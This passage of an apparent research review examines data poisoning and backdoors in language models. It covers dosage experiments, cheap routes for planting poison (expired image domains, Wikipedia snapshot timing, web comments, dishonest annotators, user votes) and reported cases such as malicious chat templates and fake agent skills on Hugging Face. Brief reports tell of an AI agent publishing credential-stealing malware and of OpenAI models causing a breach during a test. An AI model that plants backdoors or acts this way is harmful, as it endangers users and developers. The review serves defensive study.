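The ratio of clean to poisoned examples affected how well the backdoor stayed hidden. When there were at least as many clean examples as poisoned ones, 31 of the 36 successfully poisoned models misbehaved on no more than 2% of prompts without the trigger. When poisoned examples outnumbered clean ones, only 7 of 27 did. An attacker who uses too many poisoned examples is therefore easier to catch, because the model will misbehave in ordinary testing.

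An attack's success also depends on which poisoned examples the attacker uses. In *Pick Your Poison*, Muhamed, Diab and colleagues (2026) kept the model, the clean data and the number of poisoned examples the same and changed only which poisoned examples they used. The success rate ranged from 3% to 80%. Most researchers choose their examples at random, so the published numbers probably overestimate how many a careful attacker would need. A developer shouldn't treat 750, or any other number, as a safe limit.

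Bowen, Murphy and colleagues (2025) report in *Scaling Trends for Data Poisoning in LLMs* that larger models generally learn more from the same amount of poisoned data. They fine-tuned 24 open-weight models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters on datasets of 5,000 examples, of which up to 2% (100 examples) were poisoned. One dataset taught the models to answer harmful questions, another to be hostile to a politician, and a third to write insecure code when a trigger was present.

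After five passes through the data, larger models had learned significantly more of the first two behaviours. The trend was the same for the code backdoor but could have been due to chance. Google's Gemma 2 family was an exception, as its larger versions apparently learned less of the harmful behaviour. The researchers couldn't tell whether the large versions were unusually resistant or the small ones unusually vulnerable. Because all the datasets were the same size, the study provides evidence about model size but can't be used to determine whether the number or the percentage of poisoned examples matters.

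### When clean data makes the poison stronger

In the experiments so far, adding clean data did little to stop a backdoor. Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) found in *Homeopathic Learning* that it can even create one. The title refers to the false homeopathic belief that diluting a remedy makes it stronger, because dilution did strengthen the effect of some poisoned datasets.

In their main experiment, the researchers used a harmless hidden behaviour, answering in German when a trigger appeared. The training examples contained no German, but they came from a model instructed to speak German, and earlier research had shown that a model can pass on its behaviours through apparently unrelated text. The researchers fine-tuned Qwen3-8B, an open-weight model with 8 billion parameters, on 5,000 of these examples, and it never answered in German. When they added 100,000 clean examples of the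 same task, it answered in German 72% of the time when the trigger was present and never without it.

Longer training did not explain the difference. The researchers trained a model on the poisoned examples alone for as many steps, and the backdoor did not appear. Training on 20 times as many poisoned examples, still without clean ones, produced German answers at most 4% of the time. When they kept the total at 30,000 examples and varied the poisoned share, the success rate peaked at 58.7% with 30% poisoned data and fell to zero at 100%.

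This is probably because the poisoned examples are ambiguous on their own. The task and the trigger always appear together, so either could explain the unusual behaviour, and the model tends to link it to the task, which is more prominent. Clean examples show the same task without the trigger or the behaviour, which rules out the task as the cause and leaves the trigger.

Clarke and colleagues express this idea in a simple formula for L, the fraction of the behaviour that the model shows when it sees the trigger:

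L = 1 / (1 + c/p + c/(a + q × n))

Here p is the number of poisoned examples and n the number of clean ones. The variable q measures how similar the clean examples are to the poisoned ones, from 0 (unrelated) to 1 (the same task). The constants a and c measure the model's resistance to linking the behaviour to the task and to the trigger, respectively. The researchers set a to 50 and c to 1,500 for illustration.

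With 5,000 poisoned examples and no clean ones, L is 1/(1 + 0.3 + 30), or about 3%. Adding 100,000 closely matching clean examples shrinks the last term from 30 to 0.015 and raises L to 76%, close to the 72% in the experiment. If the clean examples are unrelated, q is zero and L stays at 3%. With only 100 poisoned examples, L can't exceed about 6%, however much clean data there is. In the experiment, Qwen3-8B needed about 500 poisoned examples.

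The formula can't explain why Gemma 3, a smaller model, learned the backdoor from 50,000 poisoned examples with no clean data.

These results seem to contradict Souly and colleagues' finding that the amount of clean data hardly mattered, but the two studies varied different kinds of clean data. When Souly and colleagues fine-tuned Llama, they varied the amount of unrelated data. For every poisoned example, they always included one refusal of a harmful request without the trigger, so their datasets contained the contrast that Clarke and colleagues first left out. In pretraining, a poisoned document is also always surrounded by a huge amount of ordinary text, some of which may provide the contrast, but Clarke and colleagues did not test pretraining.

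The effect can also arise without an attacker. Some developers use inoculation prompting, a safety method that adds an instruction asking for bad behaviour to training examples that show it. The aim is for the model to link the behaviour to the instruction and behave well otherwise. Clarke and colleagues tried this with examples of a model cheating on small tasks. After training on these examples alone, Qwen3-8B gave harmful or hostile answers to unrelated questions 6.7% of the time when the instruction was present, compared with 4.3% before training. When only a fifth of the training examples showed cheating and the rest were clean, the rate rose to 15.7%. Under a normal instruction, the rate stayed at about 4.5%.

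A developer could therefore train a test model on a suspicious dataset, find nothing wrong, and still get a backdoor after combining that dataset with good data. Testing the final mixture would be safer, but the developer would have to repeat the test whenever the mixture changed. Even a prompt close to the trigger may not reveal the whole problem. In the cheating experiment, a similar instruction that the model had never seen brought out only part of the bad behaviour, with harmful answers 9.5% of the time.

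## Studies of how poisoned data could enter a training set

In the dosage experiments, the researchers put the poison into the training data themselves. A real attacker has to get it past the people and software that collect the data, often without knowing what they will collect. Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) noted in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* that a large body of research had assumed this was possible. They were the first to demonstrate it, using image datasets and Wikipedia.

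### Datasets that are lists of web addresses

The maintainers of many large image datasets publish a list of web addresses with captions instead of the images themselves, because storing the images would cost too much or raise copyright and privacy problems. Anyone who trains on the dataset uses a program to download each image from its original website. The maintainers may have checked an image in 2021, but someone who downloads the dataset in 2026 gets whatever the website supplies at that time.

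Most changes are harmless. But website owners only rent their domain names, and when an owner stops paying, anyone can take over the name. The new owner controls what appears at every address under it, including those in the dataset. The captions stay the same because they are part of the list.

In 2022, Carlini and colleagues looked up the domains in ten datasets that list images by URL, and they later priced the domains that were for sale. In LAION-400M, a list of 408 million captioned images, 0.71% of the images were on expired domains. An attacker could have controlled 0.01% of the dataset, about 40,000 images, for at most $60 a year, or roughly 0.15 cents per image. For $1,000, an attacker could have controlled at least 0.05%, about 200,000 images, at half a cent each. The cost per image rises because some domains host far more of the listed images than others, and an attacker would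 first buy those with the most images per dollar.

The attack affects only people who download the dataset after the domain changes hands. To count these downloads, the researchers bought several expired domains from each dataset and logged the requests, without supplying any images. They found more than 800 downloads that an attacker could have poisoned. Even a new dataset can be vulnerable. COYO-700M took nearly a year to collect, and on the day of its release an attacker could have bought control of about 0.1% of its images for $1,000.

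The researchers also tested the effect on a private copy of LAION-400M, replacing 1,000 images for each target. The resulting model gave six of ten target images the wrong label the researchers had chosen. In a second test, an image generator's safety filter, which relied on the model, flagged nine of ten harmless images as unsafe. A thousand images is 0.00025% of the dataset, and $60 would have bought 40 times as many. However, the attacker would need images with suitable captions and so couldn't always use the cheapest domains.

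Conceptual Captions 3M, Conceptual 12M, LAION-400M and the three parts of LAION-5B now include a digital fingerprint of each image, which a download program can use to reject altered images. LAION (2024), the non-profit that publishes the LAION datasets, computed the fingerprints for LAION-5B in March 2023 because of the study, and kept them for the revised version, Re-LAION-5B.

The fingerprints protect only people who check them, and checking is optional for LAION-400M because the check also rejects images that have changed harmlessly. Three datasets released after the study first appeared, including Falcon RefinedWeb, had no fingerprints. *Public Domain 12M* (2024) describes an image dataset that avoids the problem because its maintainers store their own copies of the images, which is legal because the images are in the public domain.

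Carlini and colleagues checked two of the datasets for signs that someone had already used this attack and found none. The one suspicious domain belonged to a speculator who was showing advertisements on it.

### Wikipedia snapshots

Text datasets usually contain the text itself, so an attacker has to alter it before someone collects it. Wikipedia is an obvious target because anyone can edit it and nearly every language model learns from it. Its volunteers undo about half of all bad edits within five minutes. But Wikipedia doesn't allow developers to crawl the live site, and publishes scheduled snapshots, or complete copies, for them to use instead. If Wikipedia copies an article after a bad edit but before its correction, the bad version stays in that snapshot permanently.

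In 2022, snapshots started on known dates and copied the articles in a fixed order, so an outsider could estimate when a particular article would be copied, usually to within about half an hour.

Carlini and colleagues used 18 months of Wikipedia's public edit history to measure how long corrections took, without making any edits themselves. They combined this with the error in their estimates of when pages would be copied into the snapshot. They counted an edit as a success only if it came before the copy and was unlikely to have been undone by then. On average, 6.5% of an attacker's edits to English Wikipedia would have ended up in the snapshot. The researchers chose cautious values for the timing, but they did not account for Wikipedia blocking the attacker or limiting the rate of edits.

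Of the 35 other language editions of Wikipedia examined, 22 were easier to poison than the English one. The highest estimate was 25.3%. Smaller editions take less time to copy, which makes the timing more predictable, and models for those languages often depend more heavily on Wikipedia.

In January 2026 the Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, cut its snapshots from two a month to one and began publishing files from a new export system. The Foundation's notice, *Publish Dumps 2* (2026), describes the new files as more stable and doesn't mention security. The old system still produces its main file of article text. Attackers now have half as many opportunities. The 6.5% estimate is from 2022, and someone would have to repeat the measurement to know whether it still holds.

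### Comparing the Wikipedia estimate with the doses

Zhang and colleagues used the 6.5% figure to argue that their poisoning experiments were realistic. Wikipedia made up 4.3% of the training data for OLMo, an open language model, so they multiplied the two percentages and concluded that an attacker could poison up to 0.27% of the dataset through Wikipedia alone. That is almost three times the proportion they poisoned in most of their experiments, and 270 times the lowest proportion that clearly worked.

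The comparison makes the attack look easier than it is. The 6.5% is the share of edits that would succeed, so an attacker would have to edit every article in English Wikipedia to reach 0.27% of the dataset. The calculation also treats everything in a poisoned article as poison, so the attacker would have to replace the full text of each one, which Wikipedia's editors would notice.

Counting documents gives a more useful estimate. At a success rate of 6.5%, getting 250 poisoned documents into a snapshot would take about 3,850 edits, a large but plausible number for someone with automated accounts. Getting in the 500,000 documents used in the agent experiments would take about 7.7 million edits, more than the number of articles on English Wikipedia. Editing Wikipedia might therefore be a practical way to plant the simplest backdoors, but not the more dangerous ones that researchers have tested.

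Wikipedia's share of the data also varies between datasets. It supplies only 0.067% of the documents in Dolma 3, a newer dataset from the same project as OLMo. This can't be compared directly with 4.3%, which probably measures the amount of text. Still, an attacker who doesn't know a developer's mixture can't know how much effect a successful edit would have. All these estimates apply to the snapshot before the developer has filtered anything.

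### Comments on ordinary web pages

Graf and colleagues followed the poison further, through the filters that developers use. They studied comment sections, which let an attacker add text to websites that belong to other people. Most pretraining text comes from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, and the researchers estimated the chance that a comment aimed at a random page in the archive would end up in a training set:

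P(included) = P(page has comments) × P(comment survives text extraction) × P(page survives filtering)

In a sample of 181,857 pages, 3.4% had a comment section. The researchers replaced comments in the stored copies with their own text and ran the pages through the software used to make Dolma 3. The text-extraction step kept 71.9% of the comments, and the filters then kept 5.5% of the pages. Multiplying the three percentages gives 0.13%.

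An attacker would therefore have to try about 190,000 random pages to get 250 poisoned ones into the training set. Most of those attempts would fail because the page had no comment section. About 4% of posted comments would survive, so an attacker who chose suitable pages would need only about 6,300 comments.

Both numbers are probably too low. The planted comments averaged 37.5 words, while the documents in the 250-document experiments averaged 1,680 tokens. If the amount of text matters as well as the number of documents, the attacker would need many more comments. The calculation also leaves out spam filters and human moderators, because the researchers posted comments only on their own test sites.

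Graf and colleagues found that attackers can't get text into Common Crawl by placing advertisements on other people's pages, because Common Crawl saves a page before its advertisements load.

Some developers have a language model rewrite web text before they train on it. In tests, rewriting removed the poison meant to make models produce gibberish but preserved about two-thirds of the planted claims about companies and products. The gibberish backdoor may therefore be one of the easiest to remove in practice, even though it needs very few documents in experiments. A false claim in ordinary English is harder to catch because it looks like normal text.

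### What filters remove

According to *Olmo 3* (2025), the model's developers started with 252.6 billion web documents. They removed pages from blocked websites, pages with a lot of internal repetition and pages with common spam phrases, then removed exact and near duplicates. Removing duplicates defeats an attacker who publishes the same page a thousand times. It is less useful against someone who posts the same comment under a thousand different articles, because the software compares whole documents. In the comment study, removing duplicates did not change how many poisoned pages survived.

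The best evidence on filters comes from people who are already trying to poison AI models. Some website owners who object to AI companies taking their content use software that gives crawlers bad data. One type is a crawler trap, an endless maze of computer-generated pages that wastes the crawler's time. Another is a service that supplies text and code with deliberate errors. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Anti-AI in the Wild*, collected output from three of these tools and ran it through their reconstructions of the filters behind three public text datasets:

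| Material | Survived FineWeb's filters | Survived C4's filters | Survived DCLM's filters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text with deliberate errors | 13.0% | 50.8% | 0.1% |
| Pages from a crawler trap | 6.7% | 3.6% | 2.0% |
| Genuine technical documentation | 0.3% | 55.3% | 0.2% |
| Random unfiltered web pages | 8.7% | 15.3% | 0.2% |

The text with deliberate errors survived more often than random web pages under two of the three sets of filters, partly because most random pages aren't in English. Genuine technical documentation is a fairer comparison, since most of the service's text imitates it. FineWeb's filters removed more of the genuine documentation than of the imitation. They removed text based on its format, and none of the filters removed a document because it was wrong.

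The result for code was worse. The filters for StarCoder2, a model that writes code, kept 93.6% of the service's code and 95.0% of ordinary code from public repositories. In a sample the researchers checked by hand, 66.5% of the service's code files contained errors before filtering and 65.2% after. This test assumes someone has put the code in a public repository, because StarCoder2's training data doesn't come from web pages.

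Changing a single formatting detail in the output of one homemade crawler trap lowered its survival rate under FineWeb's filters from 91.9% to 16.4%. Developers of open models publish their filters so that others can check and reuse them, but this also lets an attacker test poison before releasing it. Commercial developers rarely say what their crawlers collect or how they filter it, which makes an attacker's task harder but also prevents outsiders from checking whether their filters are any better.

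Common Crawl has already collected some of this material. Between January and June 2026, it stored 564 different documents from three websites running such tools, although only 14 came from the service that supplies deliberate errors. The researchers also searched part of FineWeb and found one page from a crawler trap. Common Crawl had stored 36 of that trap's pages in the period they searched, so about 3% survived filtering, almost exactly the share the researchers predicted using their reconstructed filters.

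Zhang, Jiang and colleagues did not train a model on these documents, so their effect is unknown. The figure of 564 does not show that models trained on this data have backdoors, because the documents contain unrelated errors or nonsense. In the experiments where 250 documents were enough, every document taught the same behaviour.

### Hubs and small fine-tuning sets

An attacker can avoid the web filters by uploading a ready-made dataset to a hub, but has to get someone to use it. *Understanding the Supply Chain and Risks of Large Language Model Applications* (2025) examined 2,406 datasets and found that 72.8% had been downloaded no more than ten times. Few people would probably download a poisoned dataset unless it imitated a popular one or became part of one.

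If one of these datasets were poisoned, the damage would be hard to trace. The researchers could identify links to other datasets for only 68 of the 2,406 datasets. A developer who learns that a dataset is poisoned will therefore often be unable to tell which others include the same data. Some of the datasets also contained wrong labels, apparently by accident, and labels that an attacker had changed deliberately would look much the same.

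Fine-tuning sets are an attractive target because fewer than 100 poisoned examples can plant a simple backdoor. Zhang, Rando and colleagues consider this route less practical than poisoning pretraining data, because commercial developers often check their fine-tuning data by hand. Those checks don't protect a small company that downloads a few thousand examples and trains on them without reading any. A person can inspect a dataset of that size, though not a web archive, so the company could greatly reduce the risk with modest effort.

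### Annotators and user feedback

Developers also train models on human preferences. An annotator, often employed by an outside company, reads two answers and marks the better one. *Cost-Minimized Label-Flipping Poisoning Attack to LLM Alignment* (2025) argues that the most realistic attacker is a dishonest annotator, who can mark the worse answer as better but cannot change the answers.

Estimates differ widely on how many choices such an attacker would have to change. *SAFER* (2025) cites experiments in which reversing 0.3% of the choices was enough to manipulate a model, and others in which poisoning 0.5% of the data planted a backdoor. *GREAT* (2025) gives a range of 1% to 5% for earlier attacks. *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF* (2026) cites a theoretical analysis in which Nika and colleagues found that an attacker who can only add new comparisons may need many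 of them.

In a dataset of 100,000 comparisons, 0.3% is 300, and one annotator could easily label that many. But in the experiments with the lowest figure, the researchers picked the most damaging choices to reverse, while a real annotator sees only their assigned comparisons. Giving each comparison to several people would make the attack even harder, since the honest annotators could outvote the dishonest one.

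An attacker may not need a job as an annotator if the developer trains on users' votes. In *LLM Hypnosis*, Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues (2025) showed that a single user with an ordinary account could change a model's behaviour for everyone, using only prompts and votes on the answers. In their tests, this planted invented facts and false financial news, and made the model more likely to write insecure code. The danger to a commercial chatbot depends on how much influence its developer gives any one user. Limiting votes per account would help, although an attacker could open more accounts.

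## Cases of poisoned data, models and tools published online

Carlini and colleagues found no sign of real attacks in the datasets they checked, but people have since reported real cases involving web text, model files and tools for AI agents. Anyone can usually examine the published material, but it is much harder to show that a developer trained a model on it.

### A prompt library in a model's training data

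In January 2025, people discovered that a short request mentioning a well-known jailbreaker could get R1, an open-weight model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, to drop its safeguards. The jailbreaker, known as Pliny the Liberator, kept a public GitHub library of jailbreaks for more than 25 models. The request worked without web access, so R1 could not have looked up the library. In *Poison in the Pipeline*, Figueroa and Pliny the Liberator (2025) concluded that R1 had learned from the library during training, and called this a real-world case of data poisoning.

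If they are right, a prompt library written to attack existing models poisoned a later one because a crawler collected it. Their article contains no evidence that Pliny posted the library to poison later models. In July 2024, Dominick Romano, who hosts online discussions about AI, had predicted that text planted in public datasets would affect new models after about six months. Figueroa treats R1 as confirmation of this prediction.

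The argument contains two claims. The first, that R1's training data included something about Pliny, is probably true because the model apparently recognised the name, but the text could have been social media posts or articles about Pliny rather than the library itself. The second is that this text weakened R1's safeguards. Testing that would require making the same request with an invented name, or comparing R1 with a copy trained without the library. The article reports neither test, and the "confirmation" it lists is Figueroa's own post on X.

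Both writers also gain from the story. It adds to Pliny's reputation, and Figueroa works at 0DIN, which sells a security scanner for AI systems. DeepSeek could settle the question by searching its training data for the library's text, but the article includes no statement from the company.

### Retrieval and training

Many chatbots now search the web before they answer. In this process, called retrieval, the software adds the pages it finds to the prompt, and the model uses them along with the user's question to write its answer. Retrieval doesn't change the model's parameters, so a false page can affect answers only while the search keeps returning it. But a model that learned a falsehood in training can repeat it without a web connection, long after the page is gone.

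In February 2026, a technology journalist showed that false web content can reach chatbot answers through retrieval. The journalist spent 20 minutes writing an article that ranked technology reporters by their performance in an invented hot-dog-eating championship, with the journalist in first place, and published it on a personal website. Less than 24 hours later, ChatGPT and two of Google's AI products were repeating the ranking when asked about the subject, but Claude was not.

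*Poisoning AI Training Data* (Schneier, 2026) presents this as an example of how easily anyone can poison training data, but the speed of the effect suggests retrieval, because developers take months to collect data, train a model and release it. The answers also changed when the page did. Some chatbots had noted that the article might be a joke, and after the journalist added a line denying that it was satire, the chatbots took it more seriously for a while. One of Schneier's readers then asked Grok, which correctly described the article as a deliberate fake and mentioned the press coverage of it, a correction that also needed no retraining.

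If the model retrieved the page through web search, the search provider can fix the problem for everyone by blocking the page, but blocking comes too late if the model was trained on it. A simple first test is to turn off web search and ask again, and this test provided the main evidence in the DeepSeek case.

The same page can cause both problems. A crawler may collect the hot-dog article for a future training set, although by then it would probably also collect many articles explaining the hoax.

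### The Pravda network

The best-known case of text supposedly written for AI models is the Pravda network, a group of websites that publishes pro-Russian propaganda in dozens of languages. According to Centrum.cz's *Miliony zpráv jako potrava pro chatboty*, a group of exiled Russian professionals has identified the network's founder and operator as Yevgeny Shevchenko, who was born in Crimea and began working in web development and search-engine optimisation there.

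The network mostly republishes material from Russian state media and pro-Kremlin influencers, according to Axios' *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds* (2025). Katharina Bews, a data journalist at the German broadcaster NDR, found that the German edition had published more than 800,000 articles in three years, and that 80% of its sources were Telegram channels. In June 2026 it published about 100 articles a day, far below the average of roughly 730 a day implied by the three-year total.

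The American Sunlight Project, a group that studies disinformation, first suggested that chatbots are the sites' real audience. In February 2025 it pointed out that the sites were so awkward for people to use that they seemed to exist for software that collects text. It called the tactic "LLM grooming", meaning the mass production of false stories online to change what language models write. On motive, the group's article in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, *Russian networks flood the Internet with propaganda, aiming to corrupt AI chatbots*, refers only to a "potential intent".

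A month later, Sadeghi and Blachez (2025) of NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation, wrote more definitely in *A Well-funded Moscow-based Global ‘News’ Network has Infected Western Artificial Intelligence Tools* that the network was deliberately trying to influence chatbots. They reported that it had published 3.6 million articles in 2024. They also quoted a speech in which John Mark Dougan, an American fugitive who makes propaganda in Moscow, told Russian officials that spreading Russian narratives could "change worldwide AI". The speech shows that people in Moscow had discussed the idea, but it isn't evidence that the network's operator was acting on it.

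Sadeghi and Blachez tested ten chatbots with false claims from the network. The chatbots repeated the claims in 33.5% of answers, identified them as disinformation in 48.2% and gave no clear verdict in 18.2%, according to The Decoder's *Russian fake news network floods western AI chatbots*.

### The case for data voids

The main challenge to this account is *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, a peer-reviewed audit of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Grok. A data void is a subject that reliable sources barely cover, so a search returns whatever else exists. In April 2025 the researchers asked each chatbot 13 questions, four times from each of two countries, and collected 416 answers. Five questions came from NewsGuard, three were about widely debunked claims, and five were about details that appeared only in Pravda stories.

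Only 21 answers (5%) supported a false claim, and 34 (8%) cited a Pravda website. All 34 were responses to narrow questions from NewsGuard or the researchers. The researchers argue that successful grooming would have produced such links for all kinds of questions, and that the chatbots cited Pravda because they found no better sources. They also criticise NewsGuard for not publishing all its questions and for choosing obscure ones designed to get past safeguards. Their complaint that NewsGuard mixed up answers that repeated false claims with answers that debunked them is harder to accept, since the published breakdown separates the two. However, nobody outside the company can check how it classified the answers.

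Data voids explain how a false claim reaches an answer, but the claim could still be part of a deliberate campaign. Someone who understood data voids would try to fill them, and the researchers acknowledge that people may create some of them artificially.

Links also cannot show whether training data was poisoned, since a model could repeat a claim it learned in training without citing anything. Only four of the 21 false answers cited a Pravda link as support. About 14 of the 21 came from Gemini, while nearly all the Pravda links came from Copilot. So most of the false answers had some other cause, possibly another website, the model's tendency to make things up, or something it learned in training. The researchers think data voids are the most likely cause, but they did not test the alternatives.

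Later audits used different questions and got very different results. According to Lasi.lv's *Pētījums*, the British think tank Demos tested 50 stories from another sanctioned Russian outlet, founded in 2021 by the mercenary leader Yevgeny Prigozhin. OpenAI replied that the model Demos had tested was no longer in use and had never been part of ChatGPT. GDI's *Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (2026) used only subjects that Kremlin-aligned sites promoted and mainstream media hardly covered.

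| Audit | Questions | Answers that repeated the claims |
|---|---|---|
| Sadeghi and Blachez, March 2025 | False claims from the Pravda network | 33% |
| *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, April 2025 | Widely debunked claims and obscure ones | 5% |
| Demos, July 2026 | Stories from another Russian outlet | 16.6% |
| GDI, October 2026 | Claims with little or no mainstream coverage | 70% (Claude Sonnet 5), 71% (Mistral Large) |

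GDI's percentages look much worse than those in the earlier audits, partly because they include answers that repeated a claim and then cast doubt on it. Claude presented the claim as true in 28% of the answers that repeated it, and Mistral did so in 48%. These answers make up about 20% of all Claude's answers and 34% of Mistral's, which is much closer to the earlier audits. None of these figures measures how often ordinary users see false answers, because the researchers chose questions likely to produce them.

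One of GDI's questions was about a village that Russia claimed to have captured in July 2026. Claude attributed the claim to a Russian report of 19 July and said it had found no independent confirmation. Asked the same question eight times, Mistral sometimes stated the capture as fact and once found no evidence for it. Because the news was so recent, retrieval is almost certainly the cause.

GDI also tried blocking 191 Russian-aligned sites from Claude's searches. The sites had appeared in 30 of 34 answers and now appeared in only one, but Claude agreed with the claims about as often as before. The sample is too small to prove much, but the result is what one would expect if other websites had already copied the claims.

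### How much of this is the network's doing

The largest audit suggests that the Pravda network itself plays a small part. For *LLM grooming, measured*, Bergmanis-Korāts, Tampere and Fillies (2026) collected 18,263 answers from four AI search assistants during Latvia's 2026 parliamentary election. Answers in Russian cited sources owned or influenced by hostile states 34.6% of the time, compared with 9.8% in English and 4.0% in Latvian. Only 1% of these citations were to the Pravda network, and nearly all the others were to open Russian state media and institutions.

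The share did not rise before the election, as it might have in a coordinated campaign. Bergmanis-Korāts and colleagues mainly blame the way the assistants choose sources. They also found hostile sources most often on well-documented subjects, which data voids can't explain. A simpler explanation is that a search in Russian finds a lot of Russian state media. NDR's smaller test also supports this explanation, since chatbots cited the Pravda network for only two of 30 questions.

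In 2026, the American Sunlight Project's *How many LLM users are exposed to Russian propaganda?* estimated that chatbots give users in the European Union at least 500,000 Russian-influenced answers about Ukraine a month. The calculation starts with the number of people who use chatbots for news, uses Google searches to estimate how many of their visits concern Ukraine, multiplies by the usual number of prompts per visit, and assumes that Russian sources influence 18% of the answers.

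The group calls this a cautious estimate because it counts only one visit per person per month. The 18% matters more for judging the Pravda network. It comes from the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, whose earlier investigation, described in *Talking points* (Maristany de las Casas, 2025), was about chatbots that surface Russian state media. An answer that openly cites a state news agency would presumably count towards the 18%, even if nobody had planted anything for chatbots to find. The estimate is therefore a rough measure of exposure to Russian sources and provides little evidence about whether grooming works.

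Nobody has shown that training on Pravda articles changed a developer's model, though some of the millions of articles have probably ended up in training sets. The network's material has also appeared in several language editions of Wikipedia, which *Data Poisoning Primer* (Hershkovitz, 2026) identifies as a possible route into training data. But most of the articles are copies, so filters that remove duplicates may remove many of them. The copying also makes any effect hard to trace, because a model that learned a claim from the network could equally have learned it from the state news agency that published it first.

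### Malicious models on Hugging Face

The evidence is much better for harmful files on hubs, because investigators can download and examine them. On 26 November 2026, the security research group malspark scanned all 3.27 million public model repositories on Hugging Face, the largest hub for AI models. It found five malicious models from two accounts, according to ThreatRoundup's *Poisoned AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a RAT* (2026). The accounts offered them as uncensored models, which are in demand. WXXI News' *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* (2026) reports that Hugging Face lists more than 6,000 models uncensored by one popular method, up from about 600 in 2024.

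All five attacks relied on the chat template, a short script that formats a conversation for the model. The template often comes in the same file as the model's parameters. Whoever writes the template can add instructions to every conversation without the user seeing them.

One account created 14 repositories on 22 November. Twelve were empty and were named after models that people expected to be released soon. The other two contained working models with Windows malware attached to the end of the file, a part that the software running the model doesn't read. On 26 November, the account replaced their clean templates with ones that made the models begin every answer with a command. A user who copied the command into Windows would start the malware, which could steal passwords, watch through the webcam and mine cryptocurrency.

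The other account targeted people who let an AI agent run commands on their computer. When a common phrase appeared in the user's message, the template instructed the agent to download and run a script. malspark could not recover everything the script would have installed and did not connect either account to a known group.

黃 reports in *免費本地AI藏致命木｜Hugging Face現5款毒模型 教你3招自保* that the five models had 2,428 downloads by 27 November and 2,807 by the time Hugging Face removed them two days later. Downloading a file was not enough to cause an infection, although malspark's headline calls the downloaders victims. The user also had to paste the command or give an agent permission to run one. People who downloaded the first two models before 26 November got the hidden malware without the template that would have activated it.

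These models behaved as if they had backdoors, but nobody had trained the behaviour into them. malspark's free scanning tool can remove the malicious parts of a model file and rebuild a clean file with identical parameters. Tests on the parameters would therefore have found nothing, and a developer who fine-tuned the cleaned model would not inherit the attack.

Pillar Security (2025) had warned about malicious chat templates 16 months earlier. It pointed out that an attacker could make Hugging Face display a clean template while the downloaded file contained a different one. It reported this to Hugging Face and to the maker of a popular program for running models. According to Pillar, their replies left users responsible for checking the models they download.

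### An AI agent that published malware

In the same week, an AI agent published fake models on Hugging Face and accidentally leaked its own keys. ThreatRoundup's *An AI Agent Built Hugging Face Malware, Then Leaked Its Own Keys* (2026) describes the campaign, which the security company JFrog discovered. On 24 November, a new account uploaded files that looked like a fine-tuned version of a small Llama model. They contained a program that collected passwords and keys from the computer that loaded the files and sent this data to another Hugging Face repository.

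Fourteen seconds after the upload, the program ran on the machine that had made the upload. The stolen data included the agent's own API key, its database password and a list of its tasks. From this data, JFrog learned that the agent was running on GPT-5.4 and also operating a phishing server. Five hours later, the same account, under a new name, published a second model that had no parameters, and Hugging Face's scanners did not flag it.

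Hugging Face disabled all 13 of the account's repositories that day, and JFrog found no data from real victims. Nobody has identified the person directing the agent. The leaked keys make this one of the best-documented cases. The case had nothing to do with training, and the second "model" contained nothing a developer could have trained or run as a language model.

Both incidents followed a larger one in May. HiddenLayer's *Malware Found in Trending Hugging Face Repository "Open-OSS/privacy-filter"* (2026) describes a fake copy of a privacy tool that OpenAI had released. The attackers copied the original's description almost word for word and added a file that installed password-stealing malware. The fake reached first place on Hugging Face's list of trending models, with about 244,000 downloads and 667 likes within 18 hours, according to The Hacker News' *Fake OpenAI Privacy Filter Repo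 Hits #1* (2026). Investigators suspect that the attackers inflated these numbers to make the fake look trustworthy. If so, the download count is a poor guide to how many people were harmed.

Some suspicious uploads aren't criminal. Help Net Security's *Malicious ML models found on Hugging Face Hub* (2025) covers two models that opened a connection that could let an outsider control the user's computer. The security company ReversingLabs thought they looked like a test of a new attack method, and there were signs that researchers had made them. JFrog says researchers' uploads usually avoid causing harm, but these did not. The models apparently stayed online for more than eight months before anyone noticed.

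### Fake tools for AI agents

Attackers also publish fake tools for AI agents, and on a larger scale. An agent gets new abilities from skills, which are packages of instructions and code, and from MCP servers, which are programs that connect it to other software and data. Help Net Security reports that one campaign used about 7,600 fraudulent GitHub repositories to spread malware, and that investigators attribute it to a single group. More than 800 of the repositories posed as skills or MCP servers so that public directories of agent tools would list them. VPNCentral's *Hackers abuse Hugging Face and ClawHub to spread malware through AI tools* reports that the security company Acronis found 575 malicious skills from 13 accounts on the skills hub ClawHub.

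A fake tool can be more dangerous than a fake model because the agent using it may already have access to the user's email, files or passwords. The damage can also begin as soon as the agent uses the tool, without the victim having to train anything.

Large counts of malicious repositories can be misleading, because many of the repositories have little to do with AI. In late November 2026, JFrog found 3,501 pages on Hugging Face and 1,559 GitHub repositories that led people to malware disguised as cheats for the game Roblox, according to TechRadar's *Attackers spam Hugging Face and GitHub with thousands of fake game-cheat pages*. The attackers used Hugging Face only as free web hosting, so including these pages in a count of attacks on AI would inflate it by thousands.

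Datasets can also carry malicious code. One did in the July 2026 breach of Hugging Face, which OpenAI's models caused during a test, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI*.

### Why there are no figures for poisoned training

MITRE's lower grade for poisoned datasets fits the documented cases. Many cases of malicious code or instructions in published files have been confirmed, but no developer has confirmed that an outsider changed a major language model by poisoning its pretraining data.

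Lists of famous poisoning cases can mix real attacks with research and unproven effects. Hershkovitz writes that data poisoning "is no longer a hypothetical vulnerability" and supports this with four main cases. Two were research: a 2018 study of poisoned medical data about the drug warfarin, and work by Carlini and colleagues on Wikipedia and LAION. The third is the Pravda network, whose effect on training is unproven. The fourth is Tay, a Microsoft chatbot from 2016 whose behaviour users quickly changed by talking to it. Tay was a real case, but a present-day model that keeps its parameters fixed between training runs isn't exposed in the same way.

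Nobody publishes figures on how many datasets or models attackers have poisoned. malspark's scan comes closest to a full count, and it found five models in 3.27 million, or about one in 650,000. But it searched for malicious templates and hidden data in model files, so it could not have detected poisoned parameters. It also missed the fake models that JFrog found, because Hugging Face had disabled them two days earlier. A one-day scan undercounts files that stay online for only a few hours.

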